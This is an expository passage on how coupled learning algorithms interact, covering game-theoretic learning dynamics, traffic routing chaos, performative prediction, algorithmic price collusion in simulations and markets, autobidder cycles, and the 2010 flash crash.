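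The proof tracks the differences between the accumulated payoffs of each learner's choices. When starting positions are described by these differences, the learning rule moves and bends a small cloud of them but keeps its volume the same, so the cloud can't shrink to a point. Another quantity, like x² + y² in the example above, stays constant along every path and keeps the differences from growing to infinity. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, in his work on the motion of three bodies, that a system with these two properties keeps returning close to where it has been.

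The result holds even when the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of competitors. It requires an equilibrium in which every choice has a nonzero probability. If the game has a single equilibrium and each player makes one definite choice there, the learners converge to it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give two search engines competing for market share as an example of the zero-sum model. Real competitors usually have some common interests, such as a growing market, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

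Learners that update in separate rounds fare worse. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) analysed gradient descent with a fixed step in two-player games with two choices each. Unless the players start exactly at equilibrium, they spiral away from it until, in every later round, at least one of them puts all their probability on a single choice, such as heads in Matching Pennies.

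The learners' average regret still goes to zero. Each loop around the equilibrium adds a roughly constant amount of regret, and each loop takes longer than the last because the accumulated payoffs have moved further out. Completing k loops takes a number of rounds proportional to k², so total regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. The learners' average strategies converge to the equilibrium even though the strategies they play stay away from it.

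This average stays bounded because probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1. In the x times y game with simultaneous steps, the positions have no such limit, and Gidel and colleagues showed that their plain average diverges too. At a step of 0.1, the average of the first 1,000 positions lies about 1.45 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point. If the learners take turns, the average converges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends this to games played with probabilities and finds that, with a small fixed step, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

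### Too many drivers, too large a step

Learners can cycle even when their aims aren't opposed. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models commuters who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower in proportion to its traffic. Every driver would like the traffic to spread out. They all use multiplicative weights, a standard rule that shifts probability towards the option that was quicker last time.

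Let x be the share of drivers on road 1 and b the share at which the two roads take equally long. Each day, the rule multiplies the odds of taking road 1, x/(1 − x), by

exp(−a(x − b)).

The number a is roughly the step size times the total number of drivers. It grows with the number of drivers because more drivers make the busy road slower, and drivers react more strongly to a slower road.

When x is close to b, each day multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a × b(1 − b). If a is small, this factor lies between 0 and 1, and traffic moves steadily towards the split where travel times are equal. As a rises, the factor turns negative and drivers overshoot that split. Past a = 2/(b(1 − b)), the factor falls below −1, and each small overshoot leads to a bigger one. For two identical roads, the limit is a = 8, which is about 800 drivers with a step size of 1% and the standard scaling of travel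 times.

At a = 10, traffic on two identical roads ends up alternating, with 14.5% of drivers on road 1 one day and 85.5% the next. Each driver reacts sensibly to yesterday's jam, but together they create a new one on the other road. Total travel time is 50% higher than with an even split. As demand rises further, nearly everyone takes the same road each day, and travel time approaches double the optimum, the worst possible result.

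If the roads differ, so that b isn't one half, rising demand eventually produces chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two paths from it repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart again. Past the limit, traffic no longer settles to a steady state, but it may still be quite regular at some levels of demand. The set can be so thin that a randomly chosen start would miss it, and Chotibut and colleagues found stable cycles of various lengths that appear and disappear as demand grows.

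Throughout, the average share of drivers on road 1 converges exactly to b, so someone who looked only at a year's traffic counts would conclude that the drivers had found the equilibrium. But their regret equals the number of drivers times the variance of x, so it doesn't vanish, and a driver who picked one road and stuck to it would have done better.

Shrinking the step size over time solves the problem if the number of drivers stays fixed, but it can take very long, because regret scales with the worst possible jam. If the number of drivers grows about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, a step size that shrinks at the matching rate never becomes small enough. Chotibut and colleagues also point to simulations by Appavoo and colleagues, in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant of it failed to settle and did worse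 than a naive greedy rule.

### From drivers to prediction models

Piliouras and Yu extended this analysis to performative prediction. Their learners, such as the hedge funds described earlier, predict the same outcome from the same features. Each learner's model gives every feature a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to one. The outcome is also a weighted sum of the features, plus noise. Deploying a model shifts the outcome's weights in the direction opposite to the model's weights, in proportion to that learner's influence λ. The total influence L is the sum of the λs.

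The learners don't refit from scratch. In each round, they use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by

exp(−step size × slope of the error in that weight)

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It is the commuters' rule with features in place of roads.

Piliouras and Yu proved that the system has exactly one stable point as long as no feature is redundant. Unlike in many performative problems, this point also gives the lowest total error, so learners that don't reach it are less accurate than they could be. They also proved that, under some technical conditions and for any fixed set of influences, the learners converge to the stable point from any start where every weight is above zero, if their steps are small enough. The learners may use different step sizes within a bounded ratio. The theorem gives no threshold for how small the steps must be.

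The proof shows why small steps work here but fail for the gang and the bank. Although each learner minimises only its own error, a single function of all the models, which game theorists call a potential function, falls whenever any model changes, as long as the steps are tiny. The learners therefore behave like one learner minimising that function, which can't cycle. Opposed learners have no such function, because a step that lowers one learner's error raises the other's.

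Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, found something similar for agents that act in a changing environment. If the agents share a potential function and the environment responds only moderately to their policies, independent learners come close to a stable point in at least one round. One of the methods in the paper also converges to a stable point in the long run.

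For larger steps, the result reverses. Piliouras and Yu proved that, with two features and a common step size, the system is Li-Yorke chaotic once total influence exceeds a "carrying capacity". A smaller step raises this capacity but doesn't remove it. The exception is when the stable split between the features is exactly even. The rule is then the same as for two identical roads, which can produce only an alternation between two values.

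### Eight learners settle, nine do not

The simulation has two independent features with variances of 3 and 7, and without feedback the outcome would be pure noise. The stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. With a step size of 0.05, the model is simple enough that we can calculate the carrying capacity by hand, or at least the point where instability begins.

Suppose all the learners start alike, with weight p on the first feature and 1 − p on the second. The slope of the error is 6(1 + L)p in the first weight and 14(1 + L)(1 − p) in the second. The difference is 20(1 + L)(p − 0.7), which is zero at the stable point. Multiplied by the step of 0.05, it becomes (1 + L)(p − 0.7), so each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

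exp(−(1 + L)(p − 0.7)).

Near 0.7, a small gap in p corresponds to a gap 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or 1/0.21, times as large in the logarithm of the odds. The update subtracts 1 + L times the gap from that logarithm. Converting back to p, each round multiplies the gap by

1 − 0.21(1 + L).

This factor is the slope of the update rule at the stable point. It reaches −1 when L is about 8.5. If each learner has an influence of 1, a group of eight settles and a group of nine oscillates.

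| Total influence L | Slope at the stable point | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | settles at 0.7 without overshooting |
| 8 | −0.89 | overshoots by 11% less each round and settles |
| 9 | −1.10 | ends up alternating between 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | −2.15 | chaotic |

At L = 14, a run that starts at 0.2 has weights of 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34 over the first eight rounds. A second run that starts at 0.201 stays close to it for a while, but after 17 rounds the weight is 0.52 in one run and 0.36 in the other. Piliouras and Yu repeated their simulations with learners that estimated the slope from a limited number of data points. The chaotic case stayed erratic, and the stable cases still converged.

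The assumption that all learners start alike matters little near the stable point. Any differences between the learners' weights shrink by 21% a round, whatever L is, so the learners come to move together, and only their shared movement grows.

Small steps help a great deal. If the same learners refitted fully each round, the gap would be multiplied by −L, and they would overshoot by more each time once total influence passed 1. A step of 0.05 raises that limit to 8.5, and halving the step raises it to about 18.

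L enters the formula only as a total, so the instability depends on the learners' combined influence rather than their number. One learner with an influence of 9 has the same slope as the nine learners, −1.1, and ends up in the same alternation. Piliouras and Yu's theorem also covers a single learner, and the published simulation was of one agent with a large influence. In their slides, they suggest that the number of learners matters, because adding banks that predict credit scores leads to chaos. But as with the funds that divide one fund's capital, a tenth bank would make things worse only if it brought in new borrowers whose behaviour depends on its predictions.

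Whether this counts as an effect of coupling depends on the baseline, as with the comparisons in the last section. If eight of the nine learners stopped retraining, the ninth would have a slope of 0.58 and settle smoothly. If one firm owned all nine and kept the same update rule, they would still oscillate. By contrast, the gang and the bank cycle because their aims are opposed, not because of the size of their influence.

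### Models that never settle can have a stable average

Farina and Perdomo's mixture result is more hopeful because it applies far above any such threshold. If every learner uses a no-regret method, no learner could have done noticeably better on the data from their joint history by using a single fixed model, even if people's responses to predictions change abruptly.

A theorem about feedback can ignore how the feedback works because no-regret methods come with a guarantee that holds even in the worst case, when an opponent sees each model and then picks the most awkward data. People who react to predictions, and rivals who retrain on those reactions, can't be worse than that opponent. The proof then replaces the data points each learner saw with the distributions they came from, and the random differences between the two average out to zero. The same argument works for several learners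 if each one's rivals are treated as part of its opponent. It also holds when the data depend on the whole history of models, as when years of playlists change listeners' tastes.

Whether coupled learners settle or keep cycling depends largely on step size. For gradient descent, Farina and Perdomo use steps that shrink as one over the square root of the number of rounds, or faster if the loss is strongly convex. Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch has a similar effect, because each new batch counts for less. In the earlier example, a learner that used only the latest outcome flipped between 0 and 1 forever. A learner that uses the whole record goes 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and so on, approaching one half.

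The theorem is consistent with the chaos that Piliouras and Yu found, because their learners keep a fixed step and their regret does not vanish above the carrying capacity. In the nine-learner cycle, each learner's squared error averages about 227 a round. On the same data, a fixed weight of 0.7 would have lowered that error by about 3 a round. If the learners let their steps shrink, the theorem would apply, and in this system the steps would also soon be small enough for the models to settle.

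Other systems satisfy the theorem without ever settling. The players in Matching Pennies keep circling even as their regret vanishes. This is possible because regret compares total payoffs over the whole period. If a player shows heads too often for a while and then tails too often, no single fixed choice would have been clearly better overall.

The theorem applies to a mixture of models, not to a single model with averaged parameters. In the nine-learner cycle, the average weight is exactly 0.7, and a model with that weight is stable. The mixture of 0.57 and 0.83 is not, since each learner would gain by keeping its weight fixed. In the flipping example, the mixture is almost stable but the averaged model is not, because it lies just below one half and deploying it would produce only ones. Sahitaj and colleagues likewise note that an averaged policy may not be stable for the agents they study,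 because the environment would respond differently to it than to the policies being averaged.

Stability here is relative to the models that the learners may choose, so Farina and Perdomo overstate their result when they describe it as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. Suppose the two share forecasters from the last section could forecast only changes between −100 and 100 cents. Both could end up forecasting 100 while the actual average change was 115. This counts as stable because no permitted forecast would do better, even though the forecasts ran away and stopped only because they reached the limit.

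### When is the average what matters?

An operator can use the mixture if it can draw a model at random for each person or each day. In Farina and Perdomo's example, a school department gives each pupil a prediction from a randomly drawn model, and the pupil responds only to that prediction. No fixed model would have done better on average across all pupils. Several firms can do this only if they coordinate their draws, as the last section explained.

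An average also suffices when the costs and benefits simply add up. If each road charged a flat toll per car, its yearly takings would be the same whether traffic split evenly or swung between 14.5% and 85.5%, but drivers would spend 50% more time on the road if it swung. Total delay rises faster than traffic does, so a very busy day adds more delay than a quiet day saves. A stable average also gives little assurance about anything with a breaking point, such as a bank's reserves or a hospital's beds, because a single large swing in the models can exceed the limit.

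The average may also converge too slowly to be useful. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the error remaining after T rounds of gradient descent is 1.5/√T times the largest change in loss that a different model could cause on any one data point. The bound is still 25% of that maximum after 36 deployments, which might be a year's worth for a large platform, and it takes 10,000 deployments to reach 1.5%. This is the worst case, and real systems may do much better. But Chotibut and colleagues suggest that drivers in a city the size of New York might need hundreds of years to make up for their early regret.

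## What happens when pricing and bidding algorithms learn against each other?

In 2011 two Amazon sellers each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for more than a million dollars. Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist whose laboratory needed a copy, watched the listings for days and worked out why. He reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that one seller, profnath, set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

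Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they grew 27% a day. On the first day profnath's copy cost $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook's at about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds would bring that to $23.7 million, and bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook followed to $134.97. At the same growth rate, prices would have returned to the peak in about seven weeks.

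This is the simplest form of reinforcing coupling. If either seller had held its price still, the other would have adjusted once and stopped. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and set its markup high enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. Any markup above 0.17% would have pushed prices up.

Neither program learned, because both multipliers stayed the same as prices rose. A program that learned from its sales would have had a reason to stop raising its price, since nobody buys a textbook for a million dollars. Learning prevents this kind of price spiral, but it can cost buyers money in other ways.

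### Two learners in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products and choose their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each program uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for each situation (here, the two prices charged last period) and a column for each of 15 possible prices, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program revises the entry it has just used:

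new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the value today of a unit of profit next period. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an entry of 20 becomes 20.15 after its action yields a profit of 2 and leads to a situation worth 20.

At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they experiment less and more often charge the price with the highest estimated profit. They are given no information about demand and can't communicate, and each is instructed only to maximise its own profit.

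Under mild conditions, Q-learning provably finds the best strategy against a rival whose rule is fixed. With two learners the proof no longer holds, because each one's best strategy changes as the other learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked each session for convergence, which they defined as neither program's pricing rule changing for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this criterion.

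The algorithms set high prices. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is what firms earn in ordinary one-off competition and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, average profits ranged from 70% to 90% on this scale.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in the next period, a short price war followed, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what economists mean by collusion.

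The gain depends on the market and on what the programs can remember:

| Setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Two short-sighted programs (δ = 0.35) | 16% |
| Two programs with no memory of past prices | little more than rounding to the price grid produces |

In the two-firm case, 64% of sessions ended with constant prices, 24% with prices that alternated between two levels, and 12% with longer cycles. Some of the two-period cycles may just be movement around a price that isn't on the grid, and they cost the firms almost nothing. In the longer cycles the gain fell to 79%. Even in those sessions the pricing rules had stopped changing, unlike the oscillating models of the last section. The cycles came from two fixed rules reacting to each other, as with the booksellers,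 except that here the programs found the rules themselves.

### Undercutting, then jumping back

Real sellers rarely change their prices simultaneously, so Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Their goods are identical, so the cheaper firm gets all the customers, who buy 1 − p units at price p. Each program's only input is its rival's current price. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125.

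With seven prices to choose from, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive level and neither program could do better given the other's rule. In 241 of those runs, the programs charged the full monopoly price. With 25 prices, almost no run reached an equilibrium. Instead, the programs undercut each other in small steps until the price was very low, then one raised its price sharply and the undercutting resumed, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle.

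When prices are near the bottom, jumping to a high price makes sense for the firm that does it, because another cut would only win customers who pay almost nothing. The firm loses its sales for a turn, but its rival then raises its own price to just below the new one, and both earn decent profits as prices fall again. Each firm would rather the other made the jump. In Klein's simulations, the same program always made it, and its rival benefited.

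Such a cycle is expensive for buyers even though it looks like a price war. If the price slides evenly from 0.5 to zero and then jumps back, the two firms together earn 1/6 per period on average, two-thirds of the monopoly profit of 1/4. Klein used this kind of cycle as the competitive benchmark, and the learned cycles were more profitable.

### Timing, memory and exploration

A price cut is unprofitable only if the rival sees it and responds. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations can do this because they store last period's prices, and Klein's can because they take turns setting prices. Without either feature, nothing deters undercutting. Klein concludes that making firms in his market set prices simultaneously, without using past prices, would prevent collusion.

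Turn-taking also helps to explain the cycles, since a firm that moves second can see its rival's price and slightly undercut it. The number of possible prices mattered a great deal in Klein's market but much less in the simultaneous one, where raising it from 15 to 100 still left a gain of 70%.

A program that experiments too little never finds a good rule, but its experiments make the market harder for its rival to learn. The programs also learn strategies specific to their partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Replacing one model can therefore make the other's strategy less effective, even if the other model is unchanged.

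Learners can also reach high prices without punishment, through errors in estimating demand. Klein describes work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on firms whose models leave out competitors. The two ride services from earlier each sell 10 − 2p + q rides at their own fare p and their rival's fare q. If the fares happen to move together, each service records sales of 10 − p, so customers seem half as sensitive to fares as they are. The fare that maximises revenue on those records is 5, the single owner's fare, instead of 3.33. Retraining won't reveal the error as long as the fares keep moving together.

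Klein also cites a simulation by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which that condition arose by itself. Their programs tested whichever price seemed to have the greatest potential. When the sales data contained little noise, the programs reached the same conclusions and began to experiment at the same time.

### Could firms wait that long?

The main objection to these simulations is that the programs learn too slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". Klein trained his programs for up to 500,000 periods, but he weighted each period's profit at 95% of the previous period's, which puts 99.4% of the total weight on the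 first 100 periods. A firm with those preferences would gain practically nothing from collusion that arrived so late, and it would have lost profit on the random prices along the way.

Another objection in the critique is that the competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Real firms may buy different software at different times and drop it if profits fall.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the programs learn slowly and give three partial answers. Profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, firms could train their programs in a simulated market first, and methods that update many entries at once would learn faster. The recovery of the re-matched pairs gives some support to the idea of training in simulation. But those programs were tested in the same simulated market they had trained in, whereas a firm has only an approximate model of its real market.

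Relying on averages over many runs is another weakness. Siegieda, in *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, reran Klein's market and argues that average prices and profits hide widely varying outcomes, including different cycles and degrees of collusion. A mean gain of 85% is therefore a poor forecast of the gain for any one pair of firms.

### Petrol stations in Germany

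Germany publishes the prices of all its petrol stations, and pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these data to study what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Because stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of whether headquarters had decided to adopt, which shouldn't depend on conditions at one station.

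In markets with two stations, average margins didn't change if only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, relative to markets where neither did. If both adopted, margins rose by 2.2 cents a litre, or about 28%. Stations with no local competitor saw no significant change, so better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices can't easily explain the increase. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), extends the comparison to markets with three stations, where margins again rose only if all of them adopted. A summary by two of the researchers, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), puts the later estimate of the margin increase at almost 40% in markets where every station adopted.

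This is the closest field data come to comparing one learner with two coupled ones. A station that adopts a pricing algorithm alone competes with a person, who still reacts to its prices but presumably doesn't update a model on every change. The effect appears only once the competitor adopts an algorithm too.

It is less certain what the programs did. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits gradual learning better than an immediate effect of the software. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a rise, which resembles the punishments in the simulations. Table-based Q-learning is too slow to explain this, because fitting 850,000 periods into a year would require a new price every 37 seconds. The researchers also could not see whether competing stations used the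 same supplier, whose software might coordinate them. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out. The main results concern monthly margins, so they show that coupled programs made petrol more expensive but provide little evidence on whether they made prices less stable.

### Resetting rules on Amazon

Online sellers provide better evidence of cycles. Many rent repricing software that follows a simple rule, such as slightly undercutting the cheapest rival until the price reaches a floor. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, sellers who started using such tools cut their prices by 17% on average, and prices in the market as a whole fell by 10%, so buyers benefited at first.

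The software companies then added "resetting" rules, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. Rivals did follow in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. After one seller adopted a resetting rule, its rivals' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. Prices moved in Edgeworth cycles much like those in Klein's simulations, but here the sellers chose their rules from a menu, and the software companies were the ones who learned that undercutting leads to a price war. A model fitted to the data implies that the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Cycling was fairly rare even among products with at least one repricing seller, though the model suggests that it could become much more common.

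Sellers on such platforms often compete for advertising as well, which can change the result. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies Q-learners that set both prices and advertising bids. When the learners stop outbidding each other for advertising, their costs fall, so coordination doesn't necessarily raise prices. In the paper's empirical data, heavy use of algorithms was less associated with high prices where shoppers found it harder to compare products.

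### Bidding programs that never settle

In advertising auctions, an advertiser typically gives an automatic bidder, or autobidder, a goal such as "as many purchases as possible for at most $2 each". *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) analyses several autobidders competing in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each autobidder bids its estimate of an item's value times a single number, the bid multiplier. It raises the multiplier when it has spent less than its target allows and lowers it when it has overspent. The multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, which is the value won minus the amount paid.

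With two autobidders, the multipliers always settle, although there may be several resting points and which one they reach depends on where they start. With three, they can cycle forever. The way each bidder's multiplier affects the others gives an idea of why. If bidder A raises its multiplier, bidder B pays more for the items it wins, so B's slack shrinks and its multiplier falls. With only two bidders, B's lower multiplier makes A's items cheaper, which lets A's multiplier rise further. The two multipliers can keep moving in these directions but can't cycle. If three bidders form a ring, each competing mainly with the next, a rise in A's multiplier lowers B's, which raises C's, which lowers A's. A's initial rise thus leads to a fall, as in opposed coupling.

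In a simplified linear version, a multiplier left alone returns to its resting point at rate 1, and each unit by which the previous bidder's multiplier exceeds its own resting point pushes it down at rate b. In a ring of three bidders, the multipliers spiral outwards if b is above 2. With two bidders linked the same way, the multipliers never spiral, and if b is above 1, one ends up high and the other low. Paes Leme and colleagues took their designs from synthetic biology, where rings of genes, each suppressing the next, produce similar oscillations.

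Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidders can behave chaotically. They built a set of items and bidders that imitates, as closely as desired, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour, called Chua's circuit. The multipliers in this construction change continuously, so the chaos doesn't come from large steps. When autobidders take large steps, two of them bidding for two items are enough to produce chaos. The two-bidder result doesn't contradict the earlier convergence result, which assumes continuous adjustment.

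Advertisers may not notice any of this, because they can meet their targets on average even while their bids swing. The multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, so the total slack over any period equals the change in the multiplier. If the multiplier stays within limits, the average slack therefore shrinks towards zero in inverse proportion to time. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite proofs that, under closely related rules, the auctions deliver at least half of the greatest possible value, measured by what advertisers can pay, whether or not the bids converge. Half is a weak guarantee, and an advertiser whose campaign lasts a few days can't wait for a long-run average.

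Both papers show what autobidders can do, but neither measures how often real auctions cycle. Both assume that every bidder knows the exact value of each item and that the same items come up in every round. In practice, autobidders also retrain the models that estimate those values, which adds another source of feedback.

### Two lenders that always settle

Rival learning algorithms don't always cycle, even when customers respond sharply to small changes. *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* describes a "Bank Game" in which two lenders each choose an interest rate and a minimum credit score. Borrowers take the cheapest loan they qualify for, so a tiny cut in one bank's rate can move a whole group of customers. This violates the usual assumption that small changes in a model shift the data only slightly. Yet the paper proves that if both banks use exponential weights, the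 rule that sent commuters back and forth between two roads, they always converge, given mild conditions on where they start. They still converge if they have to estimate their profits, as long as they observe enough customers.

*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) shows that learning converges in a simpler version, in which each bank picks a high or low rate and a high or low credit threshold. Depending on the parameters, the banks end up with the same policy, different policies, or a fixed mixture. Symmetry helps because two identical banks respond to each other in the same way, so their effects on each other have the same sign. The circling in Matching Pennies comes from effects of opposite sign.

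The Bank Game can have several stable outcomes, and the banks' starting policies determine which one they reach. Two towns with identical lenders and borrowers could therefore settle on different interest rates and rules about who gets a loan.

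## Were flash crashes caused by trading algorithms reacting to one another?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Traders call such a fall and rebound a flash crash. Trading programs reacting to one another probably made this one faster and deeper. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the programs caused, because there were also far too few buyers.

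### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published joint staff findings that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of them. The trouble began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Investors were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

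At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When the company had sold on this scale before, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

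High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold little at a time, were probably among the first buyers. They built a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the market's volume. The rise in volume made the sell program sell faster, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

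The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard responds to chains of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can set off the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange halts trades but still lets people enter, change and cancel orders. It then reopens with an auction. When trading resumed, the price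 steadied and soon began to rise.

The sell program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The effect of heavy selling on the price therefore depended partly on whether anyone was ready to buy.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused trading automatically after a large price move. Each pause protected one firm, but many firms paused at once and some then withdrew altogether. The orders left in the market included "stub quotes", which are orders at prices so far from the going rate that no one expects them to be filled. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at least 60% away from the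 2:40 price.

### How volume can feed on itself

A program that sells in proportion to volume can end up chasing volume that it created. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

new volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × k × old volume.

This is the rule from the share-forecasting example, with r = 0.09 × k, so volume grows without limit once k exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. The table starts from a minute in which 10,000 contracts traded.

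| Minute | Volume, k = 5 | Program sells, k = 5 | Volume, k = 15 | Program sells, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,500 | 900 | 23,500 | 900 |
| 2 | 16,525 | 1,305 | 41,725 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 17,436 | 1,487 | 66,329 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 17,846 | 1,569 | 99,544 | 5,970 |

With k = 5, the program's selling rate levels off at about 1,640 contracts a minute, and it takes 47 minutes to sell 75,000. With k = 15, it finishes in the eighth minute.

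The numbers are only illustrative. The official summary describes the loop but gives no value for k, and the trading totals don't show which trades passed on the seller's contracts. High-frequency traders would also have traded a great deal without the sell program. The example does show why neither side had to do anything unusual. In the example, the harm requires both a program that treats volume as a sign of demand and fast traders who pass contracts on instead of holding them.

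### Was the order too small to matter?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. Other traders didn't know the order's total size. Duffy (2010) had told the Senate in May that for most of the crash hour the gap between the best buying and selling prices was the smallest the exchange allows.

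These figures are compatible with the regulators' account. If a program sells 9% of the *previous* minute's volume and volume rises by 80% in a minute, the program's share of current volume drops to 5%. In the k = 15 example, the program's sales never exceed 7% of volume, yet all the growth depends on them.

Share of volume is also a poor measure of pressure on the price, because one contract passed between ten traders counts ten times. Net sales are a better measure. According to MarketWatch's summary, investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than 40% of that net selling, and more than the gap of about 30,000 between selling and buying. The order was therefore a substantial part of the imbalance, though the crash might still have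 happened without it, since the same investors would have behaved differently at other prices.

A later study examined every order in the market at millisecond resolution, including those that never led to a trade. Its abstract, in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash*, supports the regulators' explanation that a stressed market and a badly executed large order caused the crash. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that the crash was caused by Navinder Sarao, a trader whom the US government had accused of spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel.

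### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with identifiers for the more than 15,000 accounts involved. Among accounts that traded actively but kept their holdings small, they classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved, and tested whether that relationship was different during the crash.

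The researchers found almost no change among high-frequency traders while the price was falling, unlike among market makers. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, so they couldn't have absorbed a gap of 30,000.

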